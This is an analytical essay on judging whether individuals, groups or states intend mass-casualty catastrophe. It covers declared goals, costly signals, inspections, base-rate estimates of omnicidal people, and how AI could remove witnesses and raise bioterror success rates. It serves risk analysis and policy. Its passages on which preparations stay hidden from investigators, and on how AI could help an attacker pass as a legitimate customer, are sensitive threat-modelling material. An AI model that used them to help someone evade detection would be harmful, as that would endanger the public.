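A declared goal can also show whether there is anything to bargain over. In 2010 James Lee, an environmental activist, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington. According to Torres, he wanted the channel to make programmes about reversing civilisation and people to stop having children. The channel could have granted the first demand, but nobody could have granted the second. Police negotiated with Lee for several hours before snipers shot him as he aimed at a hostage. Similar details matter for deterrence, because the threat of prison may restrain someone who plans to rule the survivors but means little to someone who expects to die in the attack.

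### Belief, willingness and intent

Singer's formula reduces everything in an actor's mind to one number, estimated intent. Some AI governance researchers have proposed profiling malevolent actors by three factors instead: what they want to happen, how willing they are to use extreme methods to get it, and what resources they have. The researchers expect resources to change fastest, because a small extremist group could find a billionaire backer or steal a powerful AI system overnight.

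Zhang's profile could not distinguish the avenger from the omnicidal researcher, but adding preferences would. A colleague who agreed that humanity should end but would never hurt anyone would share the omnicidal researcher's preferences but have close to zero willingness.

The proposal grades preferences by how directly they lead to catastrophe. The most serious is a wish for extinction, followed by a wish to reduce the population drastically. The least serious grade includes ambitions such as winning a war, winning elections and increasing profits, which could make a catastrophe more likely if someone pursued them ruthlessly. Nearly every political party and company has ambitions of this last kind, so that grade does little to narrow a list of suspects. The scheme is most useful for the more serious grades, because few actors hold those preferences.

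Willingness to act also separates omnicidal belief from omnicidal intent. Many people who think it would be better if everyone were dead have no settled aim to kill anyone, and some would act only if it were easy. Pentti Linkola, a Finnish environmental thinker whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would kill millions of people. He died in 2020 and is not known to have attacked anyone.

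Torres identifies people like Linkola by asking who would press a doomsday button. The weakness of this thought experiment is that pressing a button takes a second, whereas a real attack takes money, months of secrecy, and probably accomplices, and leaves many opportunities for second thoughts. Torres says that the Columbine school shooters would plausibly have pressed the button. They were certainly willing to work at killing, since they built 99 explosive devices, but it is conjecture that their hatred of their classmates would have extended to killing all of humanity. Busher and Bjørgo (2020), in *Restraint in Terrorist Groups and Radical Milieus*, observe that almost all violent groups show some restraint, even when they have the ability and opportunity to do more.

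But technology can make the button less hypothetical. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 people who would press it, one would work for five years to get the same result and thirty would give up a weekend. If AI shortened the work from five years to a weekend, the number willing to do it would rise from one to thirty without anyone's beliefs changing. A statement like Linkola's shows who might be among the thirty. An analyst who waits for signs of settled intent will miss these people until the work becomes easy, when there may be little time to notice them.

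### Boasts, scripture and suspects

Critics of this view doubt that people mean what they say. Teenagers say shocking things to impress their friends. Rebels, as Joyce and Fortna acknowledge, have better reasons to mislead. They may exaggerate their demands because they expect to settle for less, or understate them to win a first concession and then ask for more. An analyst who takes such statements literally can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the rebels want.

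Religious language causes worse mistakes, because so many people use it. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and another in which 83% of Afghans expected the Mahdi, the messianic figure of Islam, within their lifetimes. Torres treats these believers as a base from which violent apocalyptic movements could grow. But a belief this common is very weak evidence that any one believer is a threat. Even if every American attacker held the belief about Jesus, its likelihood ratio would be at most about 1/0.41, or 2.4. The maximum for the Afghan belief is 1.2, whereas the explicit declarations in the earlier illustration had a ratio of 6,000.

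Justin Meggitt, who studies religion at Cambridge, argues in *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"* that scholars of terrorism should stop using the word "apocalyptic" altogether. Meggitt argues that people may hold apocalyptic beliefs superficially or only now and then, and that groups such as the Jehovah's Witnesses have kept them central to their faith for generations while remaining socially conservative. Meggitt also notes that apocalyptic groups are often most violent when belief is fading and members are leaving. If that is right, an analyst who judges danger by the fervour of a group's sermons may think the danger is falling when it is rising.

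Secular pessimists are in a similar position. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement want humanity to die out by people choosing not to have children, and they reject violence and coercion. Philosophers often discuss negative utilitarianism because they think its apparent support for destroying the world refutes it. Even a sincere negative utilitarian has a strong reason not to attempt this, since a failed attempt could cause enormous suffering and leave most people alive to endure it. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the doctrine. A related hostility to procreation lay behind the 2025 bombing of a Palm Springs fertility clinic, so analysts can't assume such ideas never lead to violence, but they would be badly wrong to treat everyone who holds them as a potential bomber.

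Treating declared goals as threats would also do harm. Kallenborn and Ackerman want intelligence or police agencies to monitor, among others, organisations with active apocalyptic beliefs that have never engaged in terrorism, and they admit that this could conflict with freedom of religion and speech. *Confronting Apocalyptic Terrorism* (Saiya, 2018) compares France and Japan and argues that repressing apocalyptic groups helps perpetuate the conditions that produce more terrorism. The same reasoning can influence decisions about war. Humanities Futures' *Apocalyptic Politics* recounts that in 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then America's most senior military officer, said that the Islamic State had an "apocalyptic, end-of-days strategic vision" and would eventually have to be defeated. Surveillance can also destroy the evidence it depends on. If a depressed student learns that telling a counsellor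 "I wish everyone were dead" leads to a police file, the student will stop talking to the counsellor, and so will the rare person who means it.

Torres responds to the complaint that omnicidal attackers are too rare to be worth studying by arguing that if one person could destroy the world, the statistically anomalous cases are exactly the ones to worry about. This justifies spending money on the problem, but it doesn't help identify the anomalous person among many believers. A government could also use it to excuse almost anything. Kallenborn and Ackerman raise that danger when they ask what a state might do if it thought human survival was at stake.

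A better reply to Meggitt is that much of his criticism concerns goals that analysts have attributed to people. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, quoted the Book of Revelation in his manifesto, and one scholar treated the quotation as important. Meggitt found that it was the only one from Revelation in 1,518 pages, and that Breivik had quoted Tennyson just as often. The scholar was wrong to infer a goal from a line of scripture when Breivik had explained his aims at great length. Giving more weight to Breivik's own account would have prevented this mistake.

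Reading a full declaration can also rule people out as threats, because ideologies often prescribe methods as well as goals. Gandhi counts as an extremist by Joyce and Fortna's definition because he wanted to end British rule in India, but he was explicitly committed to non-violence. Judged by its name alone, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement would rank near the top of a list of omnicidal groups, but its stated methods should exclude it. A violent group could profess peace as a cover, so an analyst should still look for signs that a group's members are sincere.

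### When words are most informative

Declarations deserve more weight when the speaker has little to gain from making them. In an online forum where members admire extremity, people win approval by saying monstrous things, so a vow to end humanity is weak evidence of intent there. The same vow in a private diary impresses nobody. If a man makes it to his wife or employer, he could lose his marriage or his job, which most people would not risk for a joke. The diary entry carries no such risk unless somebody finds it, but in both cases the usual reasons for boasting are absent.

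Consistency over time helps rule out passing moods. Someone who writes on the night of a divorce that everyone should die may feel differently by the weekend, but someone who has written it every month for three years probably believes it. An analyst should also check whether the stated aim changes with the audience. If a group's leaders promise their recruits a holy war and tell negotiators that they want control of two provinces, they are misleading one of those audiences.

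A person can sincerely hold a belief without intending to act on it. Linkola repeated his views for decades, even though this did some damage to his reputation, and he evidently believed them. But his statement about the button did not include a plan. Specific details are the best evidence a statement can provide that someone has moved from belief to intent, because people have little need to choose a date, a place or a method for something that will never happen. Such details are much less informative when the speaker may be joking. In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal*, an American environmentalist magazine, appealed for research into a virus that would eliminate humanity and spare every other species, as Kallenborn and Ackerman recount. The contributor named a method, but did so publicly, used a mock-Latin insult for the human race, and asked strangers to do the work. A private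 note from a trained virologist who had set aside a month and chosen a laboratory would deserve far more attention, even without any mention of the end of the world.

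## The case for trusting conduct over words

A virologist who books a laboratory and takes a month's unpaid leave gives an analyst better evidence of intent than one who only writes about doing so, because the first has given up time and money. Analysts who trust conduct over words therefore ask what an actor has spent, risked or given up, and whether somebody with other aims would have done the same. They can take this approach without believing that people usually lie. Talking takes so little effort that an observer can't tell who is sincere, whereas some acts demand so much that only people with a particular aim would bother.

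### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose a government tells its neighbours that it has no plans for war. A peaceful government would say this, but so would one that planned to invade and wanted its neighbours unprepared. If both are equally likely to say it, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change how worried the neighbours are. Economists and political scientists call such a statement cheap talk because anyone can make it without giving anything up.

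Costly signals are harder to fake than words. Yarhi-Milo counts an action as costly if it uses up significant resources that a state cannot recover or severely limits what the state can do later.

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked on the second kind of cost in the 1950s, when the United States was promising to defend countries all over the world and needed its enemies to believe it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argues that a threat is more than talk only if the person making it has arranged to suffer for backing down. In one of his games, a player gains 2 by breaking a commitment, so a penalty of 1 would not stop the player but a penalty of 3 would.

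*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader ties hands by, for example, publicly promising to defend an ally, so that voters will punish a retreat. The leader loses nothing unless they break the promise. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilise troops. The money is gone whatever happens next, so spending it gives the leader no new reason to fight, but a leader who cared little about the ally would probably not have spent it.

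*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of costly signal. An actor can commit to paying in instalments, as a government does when it has to maintain a base abroad, or can pay up front and recover the money by following through, as with a deposit. In Quek's experiments, large costs made senders more credible than a free statement did for all four kinds of signal, but small costs did so only when the sender could recover them.

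Words are sometimes enough. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody needed proof when Winston Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, because people expect a country to defend itself. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, describes a case in which Germany privately stated its position to Russia, without spending anything or staking its leaders' reputation at home, and argues that such messages can still change a rival's beliefs. One possible reason is that even a private threat may lead the other side to arm or look for allies. If so, the threat carried some risk for the side making it, and the theory can accommodate the case.

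### When an act separates two actors

An act that requires sacrifice helps an observer tell actors apart only if the size of the sacrifice differs enough between them. The figures below adapt an example from Slantchev's (2014) lecture *National Security Strategy*, on how states can reveal their intentions.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to admit weapons inspectors. If its neighbours then believe it is peaceful, they will lift sanctions, which is worth 10 to the state. A benign state loses 5 by letting inspectors go anywhere, because they disrupt its bases and learn some legitimate secrets. A hostile state loses 11, because it also has to give up its secret weapons programme. The benign state therefore gains 5 overall by admitting them. The hostile state would lose 1 overall even if everybody then believed it was peaceful, so it refuses, and the neighbours can tell the two apart.

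Now suppose the inspectors may visit only the sites that the state has declared. The hostile state can move its programme elsewhere, so its loss from admitting them falls to 7. That leaves it with a net gain of 3, so both states admit the inspectors.

| What the inspectors may do | Benign state's net gain | Hostile state's net gain | Who admits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit any site at short notice | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 11 = −1 | Only the benign state |
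| Visit declared sites only | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 7 = 3 | Both |
| Map every base and command post | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 18 = −8 | Neither |

Neighbours learn nothing in the second and third cases. The third is easy to overlook because people tend to treat a refusal as an admission of guilt. But a peaceful state with dangerous neighbours may have good reason to keep the locations of its command posts secret.

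The size of the reward matters too. If lifting sanctions were worth 15 instead of 10, the hostile state would gain 4 by accepting the strictest workable inspections, so it too would accept them. Neighbours who offer more for cooperation therefore learn less from getting it, although a state that gave up its weapons for the reward would at least be less dangerous.

In practice, inspections are riskier for some hostile states than for others, so they only partly separate hostile states from the rest. If 20% of states in this position are hostile, and half of those would find even the weaker inspections too risky, the chance that a state which admits inspectors is hostile falls from 20% to about 11%. Slantchev's own version, in which a state threatens a rival and may be bluffing, gives a similar result. If a threat costs a bluffer 11, bluffers never make it. If it costs 7, some do, but the risk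 of war is still less than a third of what it would be if threats cost nothing. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with costly signals, and Fearon admits that it is puzzling why real leaders sometimes do.

### Signals and indices

The state in this example wants its neighbours to believe it. Most people planning an attack want the opposite, so an analyst can't expect them to send costly signals. The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction that helps here, between signals and indices, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that actors can send signals of their intentions "on the cheap", while indices are too costly to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. For example, a job applicant sends a signal by writing "fluent French" on a form and provides an index, perhaps without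 noticing, by laughing at the right moment during a French radio comedy.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The Americans had not meant to reveal this, but they could not easily have avoided it, because the physicists who would have written the papers were working on the bomb.

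How an observer interprets an index depends on their theory of what it is connected to. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of riots in a rival's capital. An official who thinks leaders start wars to distract from trouble at home will see the riots as a sign of coming aggression, while a colleague who rejects the theory will ignore them. No government is likely to stage riots to mislead foreigners, so the evidence is hard to fake, but it may still reveal nothing about the rival's intentions. Actors can also learn which indices their enemies watch. After Flyorov inferred a secret bomb program from the disappearance of fission papers, a careful government might have kept publishing routine papers under its physicists' names.

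### Inspectors, scientists and rehearsals

Inspections are the clearest case of a deliberate signal. Schelling explains that enforcing a promise requires someone who can punish a breach and someone who can notice it. Even a guaranteed punishment deters nobody if cheating can't be detected. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes joining such institutions as a possible commitment or costly signal, but a hostile state gives up very little by signing a disarmament treaty without inspectors. Schelling also suggests building trust by dividing an agreement into small steps, so that neither side has much to lose at each step. Hosting inspectors for years is, in Quek's terms, a cost in instalments, and a state that suddenly stops hosting them also gives its neighbours information.

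An armed group that recruits a scientist has to find, pay, and hide them, and trust them not to go to the police. It isn't doing this to send a message, and if it meant to fight with rifles, it would have spent the money on rifles. An analyst can infer more when the scientist's speciality is narrow. An insurgent group that governs a city needs chemists to run the waterworks and engineers to keep the power on, but it has fewer innocent uses for a specialist in nerve agents.

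For individuals, buying materials is usually weaker evidence than rehearsing. In the earlier illustration, somebody who declares a wish to kill a great many people has a 0.6% chance of attempting it. If 90% of attackers make a certain purchase, but so do 30% of harmless talkers because gardeners and cleaners use the same product, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to about 1.8%. If half of attackers rehearse, but only one harmless talker in 200 does anything similar, the likelihood ratio is 100 and the probability rises to more than a third. Rehearsing takes time, exposes a person to witnesses and has few innocent explanations. It also tends to happen late, when police have little time left to act.

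### When AI replaces the helpers

Recruits and teachers have been useful to investigators because each is a potential witness. Suppose a plot needs ten helpers, and each has a 5% chance of tipping off the police. If they decide independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If AI can do the work of eight, the chance falls to about 10%. It may fall further, since the organiser can keep the two most loyal people.

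A capable model could remove some kinds of evidence almost completely while leaving others in place.

| Actor | Conduct that AI may make unnecessary | Conduct likely to remain visible |
|---|---|---|
| State | Moving some scientists into secret work | Building factories and test sites, expelling inspectors |
| Armed group | Recruiting specialists, sending members away for training | Moving money, acquiring premises and supplies, testing |
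| Individual | Asking teachers, colleagues or strangers for help | Buying materials, renting space, rehearsing |

Observers lose the least evidence about states, because a national weapons programme still needs buildings, while an individual's preparations may shrink to a few purchases and work done in private.

AI also weakens some of the evidence that survives, because an act that takes less effort shows less commitment. Suppose that some dangerous expertise used to take years to acquire, and that one would-be attacker in 100 and one harmless person in a million acquired it. Having the expertise would then have a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If AI cuts the work to a weekend, perhaps half of would-be attackers and one harmless person in 1,000 will do it, many of the harmless people out of curiosity. The ratio falls to 500, which makes the evidence one-twentieth as strong. As in the declared-sites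 case, making an act easier brings in actors who were kept out when it was harder.

Physical acts should stay informative the longest, because advice doesn't supply a room or materials. But an attacker who gets good advice may make fewer mistakes and so fewer purchases, and an AI agent that can place orders and draft a plausible business plan would make it easier to pass for a legitimate customer. AI use will also create some new evidence, since developers can keep records of conversations and verify users' identities before granting fuller access, which makes things harder for impostors. Somebody who runs a model privately avoids both. The purchase of a powerful computer remains visible, but so many people buy one that it would be almost useless as evidence.

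A government that expects AI to replace specialists has more reason to watch suppliers and premises, and less reason to assume that a group without scientists isn't trying.

### Preparations that look alike

Even expensive conduct can be ambiguous. A laboratory that develops vaccines against a pathogen has to work with the pathogen, and a country that builds shelters may fear an attack or may be planning one and expect retaliation. Such projects cost a defender and an aggressor about the same, so the spending doesn't help an observer tell them apart.

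People also interpret an adversary's sacrifices to suit what they already believe. Yarhi-Milo expects hawkish officials to dismiss even reassurances that require sacrifice, either as a trick or as something the adversary had to do for economic reasons. The second response can be sensible, because a state that disbands two divisions it cannot pay would have done so whatever it intended. But it is dangerous when officials apply it to every concession, because then no conduct could change their minds.

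Some preparations also change what an actor wants to do. As Slantchev argues elsewhere, mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands, because a mobilised army is more likely to win, which gives its government more reason to fight. An observer who mistakes a mobilisation driven by fear for an aggressive one may therefore be wrong at first but right once the army has mobilised.

The clearest evidence also tends to arrive last. Ramsey and Boerner's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes how American analysts watching the Soviet bloc faced this problem. Instruments could detect an attack only once it was under way, leaving at most a few hours to respond. To get more warning, the analysts had to estimate the enemy's intentions as well as its actions, using evidence that was harder to measure. An analyst who refuses to act until an adversary's conduct is unmistakable is in the same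 position as one who relies on the instruments.

### Judging aims by the harm done

Observers can also be right that an act was deliberate and costly but wrong about its purpose. Max Abrahms argues in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) that this regularly happens when armed groups attack civilians. He draws on correspondent inference theory, which the psychologist Edward Jones developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain how people infer one another's motives. In Jones's example, a boy sees his mother close a door, notices that the room is quieter, and concludes that she wanted quiet, assuming that the effect of the act was its aim.

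Abrahms argues that the public infers terrorists' goals from the effects of their attacks. People see dead civilians, widespread fear and a damaged economy, and conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, even if the attackers have demanded only that troops withdraw from a territory. No concession could satisfy attackers with that goal, so governments refuse to make any.

To test whether attacking civilians works, Abrahms examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001 and identified 42 policy aims, as the groups themselves defined them. Abrahms then compared those aims with the outcomes, counting partial success as success and limited progress as neither success nor failure. The groups achieved three of the 42 aims, or 7%. Hezbollah twice drove foreign forces from southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers won control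 of part of Sri Lanka. Both groups mostly attacked military targets. The 19 groups that mostly attacked civilians achieved none of their 28 aims, though Disarmament Insight's *Does Terrorism Work* (2007) notes that they made limited progress on three.

These numbers are less decisive than they look because only two groups achieved any of their aims. If the choice of target made no difference, there would still be about a one in ten chance that both were among the nine groups that mostly attacked military targets. All three successes also involved territory, which governments find easier to concede than their political system. Groups that mostly attacked military targets achieved three of their five territorial aims, while the others achieved none of their three, but eight cases are too few to separate the effect of the target from the effect of the aim. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a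 review of later research, cites a 2012 study in which Abrahms took account of groups' strength and ambitions and again found that governments made fewer concessions to groups that attacked civilians.

Failure to win concessions doesn't show what the public thought, so Abrahms also examined opinion polls. In September 1999, bombs in Russian apartment buildings killed 229 people. The authorities blamed Chechens, although nobody has established who was responsible. During the first Chechen war, Russians had preferred an independent Chechnya to continued fighting by two to one. After the bombings that reversed, and only 15% thought the Chechens were fighting for independence. In the first Palestinian uprising, which began in 1987, about 15% of demonstrations were violent, but 80% of Israelis thought the protesters' methods were mainly violent and 66% thought the uprising was directed against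 Israel's existence. Whatever their politics, Israelis who saw more violence were more likely to think the uprising threatened Israel's existence. The violence may have shaped their view of Palestinian aims, or people who already feared for Israel's existence may have paid more attention to violence. An experiment is better suited to settling such questions, and Abrahms later ran one on a national sample of adults. The abstract, which Schneier (2013) reproduced in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic*, reports evidence of a mental shortcut that makes escalation less effective at winning concessions.

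President George W. Bush made the same inference without knowing who the attacker was. In October 2001, when somebody was posting anthrax to American journalists and politicians, Bush said he had no direct evidence linking the letters to the September 11 attacks, but that both were "motivated to disrupt Americans' way of life". The FBI later concluded that an American biodefence scientist had sent the letters.

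Rose and Murphy (2007), in *Does Terrorism Ever Work?*, offer a counterexample. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Three days later, Spaniards elected a party that had promised to withdraw from Iraq, and the troops soon left. Many Spaniards had connected the attack with the war, and 49% thought withdrawal would make further attacks less likely, so they had not simply concluded that the bombers wanted to destroy Spain. Abrahms replied that the election had already been close to a tie and that voters were mainly punishing the government for blaming Basque separatists. But he conceded that the bombings had not changed what Spaniards thought the attackers wanted, and suggested that firm beliefs about a group's limited aims can block the usual inference from violence to extreme aims. Ninety per cent of Spaniards had already rejected the claim that joining the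 Iraq war made them safer from terrorism. This exception makes the theory narrower but more useful, since it implies that publics are most likely to misread groups they know little about.

Violence can also mislead analysts about who in a group wants what. Abrahms (2015), in *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, reports that groups become more likely to attack civilians after drone strikes weaken their leadership, and that fighters attack civilians more often the further they are from their leaders. An analyst who inferred the leaders' aims from a massacre might be describing the aims of a local commander the leaders could no longer control.

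None of this refutes the view that conduct that requires sacrifice is the best evidence of intent. Both a separatist and someone who wanted to destroy Russia might blow up an apartment building, so the bombing shows that the bombers were willing to kill civilians but not which violent aim they had. An analyst could have avoided the public's mistake by asking what other aims might have led someone to do it.

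Abrahms's own method also depends on words. It assumes that groups' stated objectives are "a stable and reliable indicator of their actual intentions", which anyone who dismisses such statements as empty would dispute. In Osama bin Laden's case, Abrahms can point to demands that hardly changed after 1998, but takes no position on whether meeting them would have ended the violence. The assumption is weakest for actors with catastrophic intent, who matter most here. Abrahms's table lists the aim of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that hoped to provoke an apocalyptic war, as establishing a utopian society in Japan. Someone who inferred from the cult's attacks that it wanted mass death would have understood it better than someone who read that entry.

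## The case for estimating how many people want catastrophe

An analyst can study a cult's purchases or sermons only after learning that the cult exists. A company that releases a model to the public has no list of suspects, and the user it should worry about most may not have said or done anything yet. Some researchers therefore estimate how many people in a population want a catastrophe, how many of those would try to cause one, and how often they would succeed, without trying to identify anyone. Life insurers similarly set premiums by estimating how many customers will die next year, without knowing which ones. But insurers have millions of death certificates to work from, and there is no comparable record of people trying to end civilisation.

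### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard instead discovers in the 1930s that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate batteries, but the secret would get out. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and people who are just curious destroy many cities.

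Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual". In his terms, the world has a Type-1 vulnerability if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The residual is therefore wider than the group of people who want everyone dead, and could include someone like Kaczynski, who wanted industry to end and people to survive. It leaves out the extortionists, who want to be alive and rich afterwards, so a count of the residual alone would miss some of the people who destroy cities in Bostrom's own story.

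The number of people who want catastrophe matters much more for some weapons than for others. Suppose it is one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide. If each has a 10% chance of success every year, somebody will almost certainly succeed in the first year. With only eight such people, the chance would still be 57%. But if each person's chance is one in a million, 800 people would succeed about once in 1,250 years, and eight people about once in 125,000. Estimating the number is therefore most useful to a government while a weapon is still hard to build, and of little use once it is easy to build.

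Bostrom thinks a general defence would require real-time surveillance of everybody, because nobody can tell in advance who wants catastrophe. He regards it as an open question whether a technology that makes mass destruction easy exists to be discovered. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is moving towards easy mass destruction and warned against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it.

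### Wishes and expertise

Holden Karnofsky (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, argues that few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and that the number who would also want to use that expertise is "even smaller". A sufficiently capable model could give any determined user the equivalent of an expert adviser, so people who wanted to make such a weapon would no longer need the training themselves.

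The number of people who both want a catastrophe and have the skills to cause one can be much smaller than the number who meet either condition. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could build one well-known type of virus. If one person in ten million wants a catastrophe, and experts are no different from anyone else, the expected number of experts who want one is 0.003, so there is probably no such person. Among a billion users of an AI model, the expected number is 100. This comparison exaggerates the change in risk, because advice doesn't turn a user into an expert, and Karnofsky accepts that controls on materials might stop even a well-advised attacker. But it explains how the world could have contained both skilled people and murderous people for decades without a catastrophe.

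### From a population to a risk

The argument can be written as a formula:

expected successes per year = population × share who want it × share of those who try each year × chance that an attempt succeeds

If a billion people use AI and one in ten million of them wants a catastrophe, that is 100 people. If 5% of them try in a given year, there are five attempts, and if each has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. If AI raises the chance of success tenfold, to 1%, the expected number rises to 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Over a decade, the chance of at least one success rises from about 5% to 39%.

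All of these inputs are illustrative, and the share of people who want a catastrophe is the hardest to estimate. The table shows how the results change if the true share could be ten times higher or lower.

| Share who want a catastrophe | Successes a year without AI | Successes a year with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| One in ten million | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| One in 100 million | 0.0005 | 0.005 |

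The uncertainty about willingness is a factor of 100, which is larger than the tenfold effect of AI. A world with AI and few willing people is ten times safer than a world without AI but with many of them. If the share who try and the chance of success are also each uncertain by a factor of ten, and the errors are unrelated, the range of plausible answers grows from 100-fold to about 280-fold. Willingness still accounts for two-thirds of the variance on a logarithmic scale.

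This is less damaging than it looks, because AI multiplies the risk by ten in every row. A developer can test how much a model changes an attack's chance of success without knowing how many people want to attempt one. The absolute numbers matter when deciding whether to pay for a safeguard. If each successful attack would cost $100 billion, a safeguard that cancelled the whole effect of AI would prevent expected losses of $45 billion a year in the top row but only $450 million in the bottom one. At a price of $1 billion a year, it would be worth buying in the top row but not in the bottom one.

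An attempt also consists of several steps, and small improvements to each can together raise the overall chance of success considerably. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 mathematical argument by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson that making several steps easier raises the chance of success, in effect by shortening the chain. For example, somebody with a 50% chance at each of six steps has a 1.6% chance of completing them all. If AI raises the chance at four of the steps to 75%, the overall chance rises to 7.9%, about five times as high. Even if AI made those four steps certain, the other two would limit the overall chance to 25%.

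### Estimates of the willing share

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, is the most thorough attempt to replace illustrative numbers with estimates. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are caused by individuals or groups of up to five. Righetti combines the wish and the attempt in one number, the share of people who would put at least a month's work into such an attack in a given year. The report estimates this share in four ways.

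| Evidence | People per million who would try each year |
|---|---|
| Past plots by people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could | About 0.01 among science graduates |
| Rates of other rare violence, especially plots against US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Number of people with relevant extreme beliefs, times the share who act violently on such beliefs | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of biosecurity experts and forecasters | At most 0.01 to 100 among science graduates |

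The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million. Righetti treats the belief-based figures as a lower bound and the survey answers as an upper bound, suspecting that some respondents misread the question. The final estimates are 0.3 per million a year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else with enough money. Each estimate has a range spanning about a factor of 100. The illustrative figures above imply 0.005 per million, near the bottom of Righetti's range for the general population.

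These estimates are judgements informed by poor data. Public records leave out plots that people abandoned or that the police kept quiet. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin, which has featured in about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. But some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Intentions also come in waves, so an average taken over a quiet period can mislead. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. A formula that treats people as independent of one another will also miss copycats, who may respond to the same news story in the same month.

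A survey could not reliably measure how many people want a catastrophe if such people are very rare. If one person in ten million wants one, a survey of 10,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance of including any of them. If one respondent in 1,000 ticks the box as a joke or by mistake, about ten people will say they want everyone dead, and almost certainly none of them will mean it. A larger survey wouldn't help, because false answers would still outnumber true ones by 10,000 to one. Surveys can measure milder attitudes, such as contempt for humanity, but researchers would then have to guess how many people with those attitudes would ever act. Torres's catalogue of omnicidal people proves that they exist but doesn't show how common they are.

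Righetti multiplies the willing share by estimates of skill and of the chance that a release would start an epidemic, and gets a 0.15% chance a year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Righetti then supposes that AI increases the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helps them plan the attack. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance rises to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%. Part of that increase comes from motive, because Righetti doubles the share of people without doctorates who would try. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, reviewed the report and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had seen Righetti's figures, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

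Insurers have more practice at estimating the risk of attacks that have never happened. American terrorism insurance law requires them to estimate their losses from invented events, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material across Atlanta. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing the same for AI. One team would write detailed stories about how a catastrophe might happen, and underwriters would separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The two groups would then repeat the exercise to add more scenarios over time. This would partly correct for what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. The exercise could also calm people down, because a story that needs ten things to go wrong can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

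The method is better suited to estimating damage than to counting attackers. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers are told to assume that the bomb has gone off, so they don't need to know how many people want to build one. An underwriter pricing an AI catastrophe would need that number, and would face the same shortage of evidence as Righetti. Carpenter and colleagues offer a procedure for producing such estimates and a mathematical model of how they might improve with repetition, but they will improve only if the underwriters have something to learn from between rounds.

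### Whether skilled people are more willing

Multiplying the share of people who want a catastrophe by the average chance of success is valid only if those people are about as skilled as everybody else. They may be more skilled or less. Experts told Righetti that biologists may be more likely to think of using a pathogen, and more likely to try because they expect to succeed. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. On the other hand, years of training usually leave people with colleagues, an income and a reputation to lose, and studies of lone attackers find that many are incompetent.

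How much AI matters depends heavily on the direction of the relationship. In the illustrative case with five attempts a year, suppose that one person in 1,000 is an expert who would certainly succeed and everyone else would fail. If AI makes another nine people in 1,000 equally capable, whatever their motives, the average chance of success rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the risk may rise by much more or much less.

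| How likely experts are to try, compared with others | Successes a year before AI | Successes a year after AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as likely | 0.05 | 0.09 | About twofold |
| Equally likely | 0.005 | 0.05 | Tenfold |
| One-tenth as likely | 0.0005 | 0.046 | About ninetyfold |

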